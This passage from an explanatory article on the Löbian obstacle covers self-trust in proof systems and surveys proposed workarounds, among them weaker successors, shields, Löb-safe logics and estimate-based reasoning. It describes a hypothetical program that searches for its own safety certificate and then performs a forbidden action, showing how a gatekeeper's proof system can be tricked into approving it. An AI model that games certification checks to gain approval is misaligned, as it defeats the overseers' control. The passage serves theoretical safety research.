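3. T trusts itself about S by assumption. Combined with step 2, this means T can prove that if T proves L, then S is true.
4. The statement at the end of step 3 is what L means, so T has proved L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L. With step 3, it follows that S is true, so T has proved S.

If A could prove that T is right about every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. A can't avoid this by proving the claim one action at a time, because it doesn't know which actions B will consider, and proving it for any one action would amount to proving that action safe.

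The same obstacle arises for the program that searches for its own safety certificate and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Suppose a gatekeeper's proof system could prove that everything the gatekeeper certifies is safe. It could then prove that the program never finds a certificate, since if it did, it would be both certified and unsafe. That would prove the program safe, so the gatekeeper would certify it, and the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action.

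### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because Löb's theorem only prevents a system from proving the soundness of itself or a stronger system. But if every agent in a line of successors does this, each has a weaker proof system than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the successor to prove things but not to act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. A limiter or a shield allows the successor to act, but only within fixed bounds. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent A from approving this, because A has to prove only that one simple check is correct, not that everything T can prove is true.

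Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences combined with three rules about knowledge or belief. Roughly, an agent knows whatever it can prove, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows it. Common logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science include these rules, so they become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this problem while keeping a plausible account of knowledge and belief. Any such logic that keeps self-referring sentences has to weaken at least one of the rules, so an agent using it cannot make some inferences that ordinary reasoners take for granted.

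Another possibility is to replace proof with estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. If the program trusts its own methods, it should adjust its estimate when it learns that a good argument for some estimate exists, even if it hasn't seen the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but the idea can't be properly tested until someone works out in detail how the program would work.

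Solving the problem of trust would not be enough if A couldn't say precisely what it wants B to do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that can't specify its goal exactly will struggle to guarantee that a more intelligent successor serves that goal, even if the successor isn't hostile.
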